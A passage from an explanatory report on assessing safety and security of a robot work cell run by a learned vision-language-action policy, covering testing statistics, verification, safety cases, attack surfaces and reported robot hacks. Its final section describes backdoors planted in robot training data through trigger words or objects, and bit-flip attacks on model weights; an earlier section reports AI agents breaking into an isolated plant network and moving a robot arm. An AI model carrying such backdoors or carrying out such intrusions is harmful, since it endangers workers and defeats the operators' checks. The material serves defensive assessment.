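Results also vary widely by task. The system in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) succeeded in 97 of 100 pick-and-place trials but only 8 of 20 attempts to line a bin with a bag. Picking is probably the most mature task. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate in *Where Autonomy Works* that warehouse picking is over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. They note that Amazon's picking robot Vulcan works in an area without people, and that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects and places.

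Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a robot that packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention. By the rule of three, this implies an intervention rate below about one in 600, but only if the company fixed the length of the test in advance. If it published the best of several streaks, the true rate could be higher.

Remote help can also hide failures. Physical Intelligence (2026), the company behind π0.5, reports that a newer model packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people stepping in remotely when it got stuck. If that figure is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

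Most of the events behind these figures are harmless. In *Cortex 2.0* (2026), people had to intervene when a dropped screw rolled out of reach or the policy repeatedly failed to grasp a screw. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate count of dangerous events. The assessor should also ask for the test details that *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) recommends reporting: the starting conditions, time limit, definition of success, number of independent trials, rule for intervening, and treatment of communication and safety failures.

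### Proving what a network can output

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Reachability analysis does this by calculating a region that must contain every possible output.

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) starts with a range for each input and works through the layers, calculating a range for every intermediate value. Take a toy network whose input $x$ is a part's sideways offset, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and whose output $y$ is a commanded speed in m/s:

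$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier bounds $y$ between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never positive at the same time. If the speed limit is 1.5 m/s, this bound is too loose to prove that the network stays within the limit. The verifier can then split the input range at zero. On each half, one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero, so $y$ is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

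Practical verifiers also tighten the bounds by tracking how the intermediate values depend on each other, and they split only where the result is still too loose. In the worst case, each further level of splitting doubles the work.

A robot needs more than a bound on one output, since each command changes what the robot observes next. The verifier therefore starts with a set of possible arm states, $X_0$, and repeatedly calculates a set that contains every state the arm could reach one step later:

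$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi_\theta(o)) : x \in X_t,\ o \in O(x) \,\}$$

Here $f$ is the model of the robot and $O(x)$ is the set of observations possible in state $x$. If none of the calculated sets touches an unsafe region, the motion is safe for the period the calculation covers. But each step makes the calculated set slightly larger than necessary, so after enough steps it may touch an unsafe region that the real arm would never reach.

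Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifying an image classifier usually means answering a narrow question, such as whether any slight change to the pixels of one picture can change its label. A benchmark might consist of 100 such pictures, with 3.6 minutes of computing time for each. Proofs for all 100 would not cover new pictures from the camera.

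Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues found that a borderline case can change from safe to unsafe depending on the software that runs the network. An assessor should ask for a margin larger than the rounding error, and for tests on the hardware and software used in the cell.

Proofs about motion are harder still. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a classical method, divides the robot's possible states into a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). A six-axis arm has six joint positions and six joint speeds, so a grid with 100 values for each has $10^{24}$ cells. Neural networks can approximate the answer with much less computation,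 but the approximation needs its own proof.

To verify a controller that uses a camera, the verifier needs $O(x)$, the set of all images the camera might deliver in a given state $x$. Faster computers would not solve this problem, even for a small policy, because nobody has a formula for how something like a bin of shiny metal parts looks. Size adds to the difficulty, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that most tools for verifying motion avoid needing $O(x)$ by assuming that the controller receives a short list of state variables.

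Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images from the state. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small image generator with separate inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so that a verifier can cover a range of lighting at once. They tested their method on an emergency braking controller, trying to settle whether it is safe from each starting state. On the greyscale version, using an older image generator, they settled every state, including the 38% that the best previous verifier had left open. On the colour version, using their own generator, they settled more than 80%. These figures include states from which they found that the controller fails. The guarantee carries over to a real vehicle only as far as the generated images resemble real ones.

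An assessor can't expect a proof about the example cell's whole policy, because picking from a bin involves far more variables than braking for an obstacle. A proof that the policy never commands excessive speed would add little, because the safety controller already caps speed. Proof is more useful for a small network with few inputs. If such a network set the grip force from a part's width and weight, a verifier could show that the force never falls below what the heaviest part needs.

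### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the results of a set of trials to make a statistical statement about the next one, without needing access to the inside of the network. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, applied it to a neural network that steers a simulated car along a planned path. They first calculated a set of states for each step, ending at the target. From any state in a set, some command would bring the car into the next set despite disturbances. They then trained the network to steer towards the middle of each set. Training does not guarantee that the network always picks a suitable command, so they used conformal prediction to check the trained network.

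A check of this kind gives each trial a score, for example the furthest that the car strayed outside its sets, with negative scores for staying inside. Suppose the tester runs 99 trials with random starting points and disturbances, then sorts the scores. If a 100th trial comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest of the first 99. For $n$ trials and an accepted error probability $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

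$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A threshold below zero is evidence that the car will usually stay inside its sets.

The 95% refers to the whole procedure of running 99 trials, calculating the threshold and running one more trial. If testers repeated this many times, the last trial would fall within its threshold at least 95% of the time. For one particular set of 99 trials, the share of future trials within the threshold could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The probability is also an average over starting points, so the car could fail much more often from a difficult one. It applies to a whole trial, not to an hour of operation.

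Conformal prediction still requires long tests, with at least 999,999 trials for an $\alpha$ of one in a million. The new trial must also come from the same process as the old ones, and it no longer does once a different batch of parts arrives or the vendor retrains the model. Successive picks from one bin are poor trials because they share the same lighting and heap of parts. Arkhangelskiy calculated the uncertainty in *PhAIL* from whole episodes for a similar reason.

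### Covering the operating conditions

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test, so someone has to record those conditions. For the example cell, the list might include the types and weights of parts, how oily they are, how full the bin is, the lighting, the positions of the camera and trays, and the wear on the gripper pads. Each entry needs a range and a way to check it during production. For example, a light sensor can check for 300 to 800 lux at the bin, whereas "normal lighting" is too vague to check.

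Small changes in setup can greatly affect performance. When Arkhangelskiy moved a bin from the camera's side of the robot to the opposite side, GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points. Conditions can also shift within half an hour. The bin-picking system in *Pickalo* (2026) started each run with about 350 objects and performed worse in the last ten minutes, because the remaining objects lay near the walls, where the gripper had trouble reaching them. A short test that always starts with a full bin would miss this.

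The robot may change as well. 张 (2026), in *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”*, reports that an AGIBOT robot whose software learns from its work on site completed 28.6% of its workflows on its first day in a Shanghai convenience store and a steady 85.7% after the fifth. By the end of the week, the first day's test results no longer described the system in use.

Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when the part is oily, the bin is nearly empty and the sun is low.

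Simulation helps to find such cases through falsification, in which a program searches for a situation where the robot breaks a stated rule. For the example cell, the program could vary the friction, lighting and position of the parts, score each run by how close a part came to leaving through the opening, and keep adjusting the settings to bring parts closer to escaping. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification scales better than proof and needs fewer assumptions, but that it cannot guarantee the robot will always follow the rule, even when the search finds no violation.

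A simulated search for failures deliberately favours bad conditions, so the number of failures it finds can't be used directly as a failure rate. The tester can correct for this by weighting each failure by how often its conditions occur in the factory, divided by how often they occur in the simulation. If oily parts make up one pick in 1,000 in production and half the picks in simulation, each failure with an oily part counts as 1/500 of a failure. The tester has to know how common oily parts are in production, and few factories keep such records.

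Simulators also get friction, reflections and delays wrong. An assessor can ask the vendor to repeat a random sample of simulated runs on the real arm, including runs that succeeded. Repeating only the failed runs would reveal false alarms but not dangers the simulator missed.

A monitor can catch conditions that nobody foresaw by comparing each camera image with the training data and stopping the work when the image looks unfamiliar. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have used monitors like this on real one-armed and two-armed robots. The tester can use ordinary production images to set the alarm threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, such as one image in 10,000. The rate of missed alarms is much harder to estimate, because it depends on images that nobody has collected yet.

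A learned policy can move unexpectedly even in a familiar scene. Generalist reports that its model improvises, for example by reaching for falling objects, and acknowledges that this can be a liability. In the example cell, the policy might lunge after a falling part near the trays as part of an attempt to complete its task.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is unfinished, so the integrator has to argue how much evidence about a model is enough. One method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each with its own argument and evidence, and developers return to an earlier stage when the evidence falls short.

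In the example cell, the speed cap near the opening means that a part that slips there lands within about half a metre. Suppose the risk assessment concludes that one escaped part a year is tolerable if the worker wears safety shoes. The arm carries 300 parts an hour for 4,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million parts a year. Without a screen, the policy could let only one part in 1.2 million slip, and testers would need 3.6 million carries without a slip to show that it meets this limit. With a partial screen that stops 99 of every 100 slipped parts, the policy could let one in 12,000 slip. Showing that it meets this limit would take 36,000 carries without a slip, or 120 hours of testing.

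The screen makes the claim about the policy testable. One slip in 12,000 carries is 0.025 slips an hour, which is 250 times the upper limit for PL a, so the integrator requires far less reliability from the policy than from any safety function.

| AMLAS stage | Claim for the example cell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The policy has to grip parts firmly, while the screen and speed cap limit the effects of a slip | Risk assessment, tests of the screen |
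| Requirements | At most one carry in 12,000 ends in a slip, within the listed conditions | The calculation above, the list of conditions |
| Data | The demonstrations include oily, worn and tangled parts and nearly empty bins | Counts for each condition, checks of a sample |
| Model learning | The vendor had good reasons for its choice of model and training method | Training records, comparisons with other models |
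| Verification | The finished model meets the requirement on data its developers did not use | 36,000 logged carries, a search for failures in simulation |
| Deployment | The cell stays within the listed conditions and the staff notice slips | Tests of the monitor, production logs |

The data stage is difficult for a vision-language-action model because the integrator usually can't inspect the data used for pretraining. Generalist, for example, pretrained its model on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people, none of them from robots. The integrator can check the demonstrations recorded for the cell, but has to rely on tests to find out what else the model has learned.

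People who write a safety case usually want the cell approved, so they can easily overlook contrary evidence. An assessor can ask them to list what would make each claim false, and then check whether anyone looked for it.

The weakest assumption in this case is that the 36,000 test carries resemble those in production. Suppose the policy drops one oily part in 100, but the test included no oily parts. If the supplier changes its process so that one part in ten arrives oily, the policy will drop one part in 1,000, 12 times the limit. A thin film of oil may barely change the camera image, so the monitor may not react.

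A change to the cell could reduce the risk of dropping slippery parts, which more test hours with dry parts would not do. After each pick, a fixed routine could hold the part over the bin and jerk the arm harder than it will move on the way to the tray, while a sensor in the gripper checks that the part is still there. A badly held part would usually fall back into the bin, whatever made it slippery.

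## Mapping the connections and what an attacker could reach

A safety case describes the cell as it was during testing. If an outsider later alters the policy, the speed cap or the scanner's zone, the 36,000 test carries are no longer evidence about the cell that is running. The integrator of a connected cell needs a list of its connections, because each one is a point where an outsider might send data to the cell, take data from it or alter it. Together these points make up the cell's attack surface.

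### Drawing up the inventory

The integrator can start by following every cable that leaves the cell. They are more likely to miss links without a permanent cable, such as Wi-Fi, a mobile-data modem inside a cabinet, or a laptop that a technician plugs in twice a year. Recording network traffic for a few weeks helps find forgotten devices, but it won't show a laptop that wasn't connected during that time.

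Completing the list takes several departments. As Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* describes it, production staff see a robot as equipment, IT sees network traffic, maintenance sees availability and safety officers see hazards. IT staff who can see a robot's network address may not know that the robot can injure someone, and the safety officer may not know that it is on the network.

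For each link, the integrator records who uses it, what it can change and whether it leads to the safety controller. The record should include every change the link permits, even those nobody uses it to make, because a port opened for reading fault codes, for example, may also accept new settings.

An attacker can also move from one device to the next, so the integrator can draw an arrow from device A to device B wherever somebody in control of A could change what B does. Whoever gets into one device can reach everything downstream of it. Twelve devices that all accept commands from each other have 132 such arrows. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which one gateway in the plant's monitoring software had open, logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices. Anyone who took over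 that gateway could send commands to all 14.

The starting points for the arrows come from a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) lists four likely aims: hiding defects in the products, causing damage or injury, stopping production and stealing data. An attacker who only wants a ransom has no reason to hurt the worker, but could still do so by restarting an arm or changing a setting they don't understand. For the example cell, a reasonable threat model includes an intruder who already controls an office computer, a dishonest contractor on the factory floor, and someone who has broken into the model vendor's servers.

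### Links at the machine

A fieldbus is the network that carries signals between the machines on a line. The programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that coordinates the machines, can use it to start and stop the robot's program, open the gripper or run the conveyor. Many fieldbuses accept any correctly formed message without checking who sent it. In the Booz Allen test, most of the attacking AI agents simply used the devices' own protocols and operating commands, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

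Whether the fieldbus connects to the safety controller depends on the wiring. Stop signals often share a cable with ordinary traffic and use a safety protocol that adds counters, time limits and checksums. These catch late or garbled messages but don't reliably catch forgeries, because an attacker who knows the protocol can calculate a valid checksum. In the example cell, the scanner has its own wires to the safety controller, so its signal doesn't travel over the fieldbus.

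Technicians use the teach pendant, a handheld unit, to program the arm and drive it by hand. The pendant can change the task program, the payload setting and, on many arms, the arm's own speed and boundary limits. People also rely on its screen to know whether the arm is safe to approach.

Quarta and colleagues showed that this reliance can be dangerous. They took control of the main computer of an ABB arm in a laboratory through the network, without a valid login, and altered the pendant's software. The pendant's screen then showed manual mode with the motors off, while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. A technician who believed the screen could have walked up to an arm that the attackers could move.

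The arm stood in a cage, so the experiment put nobody at risk. The pendant's emergency stop and enabling switch (which must stay pressed while a person drives the arm by hand) had their own wiring to a separate safety board. That board consisted mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users could not reprogram, so a person could still have used the emergency stop, though Quarta and colleagues doubt that a misled operator would react in time.

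They also halved one setting in the motion control, which pushed the gripper up to 2 mm off its path, enough to ruin some workpieces without anybody noticing. They did not test their most destructive changes, which could have wrecked the arm, and relied instead on a technician's opinion of what would have happened. ABB has since fixed or mitigated all the flaws they reported.

Technicians use USB ports to load programs and save backups. Anyone standing at the cabinet can plug in a USB stick, which bypasses every firewall. In 2018, the US cybersecurity agency CISA passed on advice from the robot maker Universal Robots to let only trusted users near the control box and pendant. That is difficult in the example cell, where a worker stands at the open side all day and contractors come and go.

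Radio links extend the reach of such an attacker beyond the machine. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots* argues that robots running AI models bring their own cameras, wireless links and update channels, so the machine now needs defending instead of the network. The first claim is right. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup of several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone within radio range could take full control of a robot's computer, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

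Makris and Finisterre demonstrated the takeover, and nobody has reported an injury from it. But an attacker who controls a humanoid's computer might be able to make the robot fall on someone.

### Links across the plant network

Robot controllers offer network services such as file transfer and remote commands. Production software uses them to collect data, choose programs and restart a robot after a fault. One such service is the Dashboard Server on Universal Robots' arms. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-10265*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, it accepted commands to start and stop programs, shut down the robot and reset safety without a login. For the example cell, the reset is the most worrying because it could let the industrial PC, or any other computer on the same network, clear a protective stop.

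The security company IOActive (2017) found authentication problems in many of Universal Robots' control protocols. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the Dashboard Server of its PolyScope 5 software, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker can exploit it only if the Dashboard Server is switched on and its port is reachable over the network, but can then run any command on the robot's operating system without logging in. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw.

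The score measures how easily an attacker can get in and how completely they can then read, alter or disable the software, but not whether the arm can hit anybody. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that the mildest outcome is complete control of one robot, which may endanger people, and the worst is control of a whole fleet. Neither Universal Robots' advisory nor CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) discusses the arm's safety functions. An integrator with an affected arm should therefore ask the maker which safety settings a compromised operating system could alter.

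Sources disagree about whether attackers have used the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) lists it as exploited. In their May advisories, Universal Robots and CISA state that CISA has received no reports of public exploitation. At the end of October, the tracking service OffSeq still found no evidence of any. The maker and CISA are the better authorities, since customers would normally report attacks to them. But GCVE (2026) reproduces a CISA assessment that an attack could be automated, so the lack of reports is not a good reason for an integrator to wait.

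Robot middleware is software that passes messages between the programs running a robot. In the example cell, it could carry images from the cameras to the policy and motion commands from the policy to the arm. The first version of the best-known middleware, the Robot Operating System (ROS), didn't check who was sending a message, so any program that could reach the network could pose as a legitimate one and command the arm. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) summarises a scan of the internet that found exposed ROS systems, some of which appeared to be real robots that a stranger could have moved.

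In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues attacked a largely simulated assembly line that had six Universal Robots arms. Its network had five levels with barriers between them, as official guidance recommends, and the team had hardened several of the computers. Starting from a developer's computer on the office side, they took over the central control station and could command five of the six robots. Two of those five had protective software on their own controllers, but it let the commands through because they came from control stations it had previously recorded as trustworthy.

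The paper describes the sixth robot as the one that withstood the attacks, but its results summary lists that robot as compromised in one attack. Two members of the team also worked for the company that sells the protective software. Neither point changes the result for the other five robots. A barrier between network levels doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the computer allowed through it.

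An attacker who can command a robot may still be unable to hurt someone with it. In 2020, Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano found a flaw in software that connects ROS to industrial arms. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* reports that an attacker would struggle to cause damaging movements if the integrator had configured the safety system correctly, but could still cause small unintended movements and interrupt production. When the safety system was badly configured, the tool fell off the arm.

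ROS has changed since those studies. Its developers fixed the flaw behind the main attack within 30 hours of receiving a proposed remedy. Support for the original ROS ended in May 2025, and its successor, ROS 2, can authenticate programs and encrypt their messages, but only if the integrator turns these features on. An inventory should therefore record these security settings as well as the ROS version.

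A fleet management server sends jobs, maps and software to many robots at once. The plant's logistics or production staff use it, and it can change whatever the robots accept from it. An attacker with one stolen password for the server could therefore affect every cell in the building. The server doesn't need access to the safety controllers, but it may have it anyway if they share a network.

### Links to people outside the plant

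Robot makers and integrators diagnose faults remotely, usually through a small industrial router that connects to a service centre over the internet or a mobile network. Once connected, a remote technician can often change anything that a technician beside the cell could, including the safety controller's program if its configuration port is on the same network.

The routers can be weak points themselves. Quarta and colleagues located 1,044 of one brand through a search service that indexes internet scans, and found a way past the login on the model they examined. Its maker has since fixed the problem. The researchers also warn that if a robot vendor's private mobile network is badly configured, all the factories using that vendor's robots can connect to each other. An attacker could then reach the example cell through another company's plant.

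An attacker who controls the cloud link to the model vendor can change every motion the arm attempts, and may be able to do so by tampering with the model's training data, without touching its code. If the policy runs in the cloud, the vendor's servers send the motion commands directly. In both cases, the link should end at the industrial PC, and an attacker can get further only if the PC can reach the safety controller.

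Software updates can change more than any other connection can, because they replace the programs that enforce the rules. Manufacturers supply updates for the arm, the pendant, the scanner and the safety controller, usually through a technician. The ABB controller in Quarta and colleagues' experiment accepted altered system software because it did not check for the manufacturer's digital signature.

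Attackers can also target the source of updates and add-ons. Researchers found that someone could bypass the checks in an app store ABB ran for its industrial machines and publish an app before ABB had approved it, according to The Seattle Times' *Robots running the industrial world are open to cyber attacks*. ABB fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. An integrator who downloads an add-on still has to trust both its developer and the store that distributes it.

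### Why air gaps fail

The designers of many older robots assumed an air gap, meaning that the robots would have no connection to other networks. As *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* explains, they treated every component and network inside the factory as trusted, and factories cannot replace the equipment quickly now that the assumption has failed.

The air gap usually disappears through a series of reasonable decisions. The production manager wants output figures, so somebody connects the robot to the plant network. The maker offers a cheaper service contract if it can log in remotely. A developer copies login keys onto a control station to avoid typing a password, and the keys stay there. The main attack by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues relied on keys left behind in this kind of way. Nobody has decided to remove the air gap, and the risk assessment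 may still list it as a safeguard.

In the survey by Quarta and colleagues, 30% of respondents had robots accessible from the internet, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack a realistic threat. Only 20 people answered, and most were academics, so these figures are weak evidence about factories in general. Quarta and colleagues also found 28 robot controllers from several manufacturers exposed on the internet, which is direct evidence that controllers are exposed but doesn't show how common this is.

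Attackers can also reach arms that are not exposed to the internet. Universal Robots says that its arms are not designed for direct access from the internet and that a company firewall normally prevents it. But an attacker who controls an office computer is already behind that firewall. Mens told SecurityWeek that the networks around these arms are often flat, meaning they have no internal barriers, so a first foothold may not be hard to gain.

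Isolation is still useful where it actually exists. Claroty (2026) analysed more than 200 attacks on industrial and other physical systems over a year and found that 82% used remote-desktop software to reach equipment exposed to the internet. Taking that equipment off the internet would probably have stopped most of the attackers, who were looking for easy targets. However, it is a mistake to treat a cell's air gap as permanent, because a single cable can remove it.

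### Attacks that reached a safety controller

The MiR-100 is a mobile robot that carries loads around factories. Safety-rated laser scanners detect obstacles, and a dedicated safety controller cuts power to the motors if something is too close. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration in which attackers joined the robot's Wi-Fi network, which still had its factory password, and replaced the program in the safety controller. The robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. Attackers could also use the same access to disable the emergency stop.

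This was a demonstration, and the manufacturer has fixed the problem. It is still the clearest warning for the example cell, which uses the same arrangement of a laser scanner and a separate safety controller. The designers of the attacked system had separated the safety controller from the navigation computer but left both on one network.

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders in the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the computer that engineers used to program its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers shut the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The intruders installed software that would have let them change what the controllers did, which could have left workers without protection during an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

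Nobody was hurt, because the attackers made a mistake. A Triconex controller runs three processors that compare their results. During the attack, the processors' copies of the program did not match, so the controllers shut the plant down safely. Redundancy helped only because the three copies differed. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked the change, but staff had left it in the programming position.

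Later versions of the Triconex software fixed the flaw that the attackers used. In 2020, the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute over the attack. Quarta and colleagues found in 2017 that no robot standards explicitly dealt with cyberattacks, but both parts of ISO 10218 now have a cybersecurity clause.

### What attackers have done since 2025

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack in 2025 or 2026 in which an outsider moved a factory robot or disabled its safeguards. Attacks have stopped robots, but a stationary arm poses little danger to the people around it. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for about five weeks in 2025, at great expense, after shutting down its own computer systems to contain an intrusion.

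Attackers have physically damaged other industrial equipment. In May 2026, intruders forced open valves in the refrigeration system of an Israeli food plant, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) reports that production stopped for more than a week. Attacks on refrigeration controllers followed at US military bases, French supermarkets and shops in several other European countries. Over roughly the same period, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

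The security company Kaspersky counted about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. Kaspersky says this is because breaking into a controller is easier than knowing what to do with it. Whoever attacked the food plant, for example, had to know which valve positions would ruin a compressor.

That barrier is probably lower for a robot arm. Its controller already has commands for moving it and a record of how far it can move, and almost any fast movement near a person is dangerous. The Booz Allen test suggests that AI could lower the barrier further. In October 2026, the company reported that AI models had achieved all eight goals it set them in an isolated copy of a plant network. In one run, a model moved from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, an agent took only minutes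 to find a robot arm, gain administrator rights, map its protection zones and motion limits, and move it.

The models were given the boundaries of the networks at the start, and a person had to approve each potentially harmful action. Mapping the protection zones is also a smaller step than changing them. Some defences held for a while. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a switch set to local control prevented a remote motor start. Given the test results, it is unwise to rely on an attacker's ignorance of robots to protect the example cell. The scanner's stop remains an obstacle, provided the attacker can't also reach the safety controller.

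### The map of the example cell

Suppose the integrator surveys the example cell and finds a cable that is not in the drawings. It connects the safety controller to the cell's network switch so that maintenance staff can read fault codes from their office. The same port accepts new safety programs from anyone with the password.

| Link | Main users | What it can change | Path to the safety controller |
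|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldbus | The line's PLC | Start and stop, gripper, conveyor | None, since the scanner and stop circuit have their own wires |
| Pendant and USB | Technicians | Task program, payload setting | Indirect, since a wrong payload can lengthen the stopping distance |
| Network services on the motion controller | Production software | Programs, files, restarts | Through the fault-code cable, and possibly by resetting a stop |
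| ROS 2 on the industrial PC | Camera software, policy | Every motion command | Through the fault-code cable |
| Remote-maintenance router | Robot maker, integrator | Anything on the cell's network | Through the fault-code cable |
| Fleet server | Production staff | Which program and model the cell runs | Through the industrial PC, then the fault-code cable |
| Cloud link | Model vendor | The policy | Through the industrial PC, then the fault-code cable |
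| Software updates | Makers, via technicians | The software of each device | Direct, for updates to the safety controller |
| Integrator's laptop | Integrator | Scanner zone, speed cap, arm boundary, stop program | Direct |

The cable gives an attacker a route from the vendor's servers to the protective stop. Someone who broke into those servers could send the industrial PC a harmful update, use the PC to reach the safety controller, and try to get past the password. The vendor has no need for this route and probably doesn't know it exists.

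Unplugging one cable disconnects the vendor, the fleet server and the remote technician from the safety controller. Maintenance staff can read the fault codes from a display on the cabinet instead. The controller then receives new programs only from the integrator's laptop. For the rest of the year, that laptop is used for e-mail on the integrator's office network, so an attacker who compromised it there could still reach the controller the next time the integrator connects it.

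## How a learned controller adds to the attack surface

An attacker who wants a programmed arm to misbehave has to change its program, its settings or the commands it receives. An engineer can usually find such a change by comparing the program with a clean copy. A learned controller gives the attacker more options, such as planting a behaviour in the training data, altering a few of the model's billions of parameters, or putting something in front of the camera. An engineer could not find any of these attacks by reading the code.

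Unplugging the fault-code cable from the example cell's safety controller does not prevent these attacks, because the vendor still sends the policy. Most published tests use vision-language-action models, several of which are free to download.

### Hidden triggers in the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to a training set, often to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a word in the instruction or an object on the table. The attacker has to get demonstrations into the data and later make the trigger appear, but needs no access to the plant's network.

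In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained the small model SmolVLA to place a Lego brick on a black square with a low-cost SO-101 arm. The training data contained 320 clean demonstrations and three poisoned ones. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the arm went to a fixed pose and never completed the task. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as an unpoisoned model did. A single poisoned demonstration cut success with the trigger word to 6.7%. Part of that drop came from the odd word itself, because the unpoisoned model succeeded only 27.8% of the time when its instructions contained it.

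Making an arm do a different job is harder than freezing it. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted it on a six-axis arm running π0.5, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. The poisoned demonstrations were meant to make the arm ignore its instructions and put a blue cup on a plate whenever the cup was in the scene. The arm did so in 46 of 80 attempts and failed the instructed task in 72. With no blue cup in view, it completed 60% of its tasks, compared with 62.5% for a model trained only on clean data, a difference that an ordinary acceptance test would not have revealed.

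Huang and colleagues poisoned only two of 202 demonstrations, but they also controlled the training procedure, as a dishonest vendor or an intruder on the vendor's training server would. In simulation, their method completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time with 1% poisoned data. The better of two earlier methods, which mix clean and poisoned data in ordinary training, did so 15.5% of the time. Someone who can only contribute data can therefore probably disable a robot more easily than redirect it.

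One per cent of the 2,535 demonstrations in the Siemens packaging trial would be about 25, or six minutes of recording. Nobody knows whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned demonstrations matters more in large training sets. Attackers can also target synthetic data. Some developers generate robot demonstrations with a world model, which produces video of what a robot might do. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes altered input frames that cause the model to generate a dangerous demonstration from a harmless request.

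Long testing is weak evidence against a backdoor. The 36,000 test carries in the example cell's safety case put an upper limit on the rate of slips that happen by chance. If the trigger is a blue cup and no blue cup enters the cell during the test, the policy passes, and the attacker can later choose when to introduce one.

### Weights altered after training

The policy reaches the cell as a file of weights, the numbers set by training. Someone who can replace that file in storage or in transit can install any policy. A digital signature is a good defence against this, because the industrial PC can reject a file that the vendor did not sign. But checking the signature when the file is loaded does not protect the copy in the PC's memory afterwards.

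Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied changes to that copy in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. In a simulated version of the model OpenVLA, changing three chosen bits reduced success from 88% to zero in 50 attempts, while 300 random changes did little harm. Models that generate motion by gradual refinement, such as π0, needed roughly 100 to 300 changes. On a real six-axis arm placing a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts when intact, 16 of 20 with 100 random changes and none of 20 with 100 chosen changes.

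The attacker in this scenario has to know the exact weights and run a program on a computer that shares memory with the policy. Researchers have shown that one program can disturb another's memory through hardware faults, but Gao and colleagues wrote the altered values into the model directly. Their robot test therefore shows how an altered model behaves, but not that an attacker could deliver a hundred precise faults.

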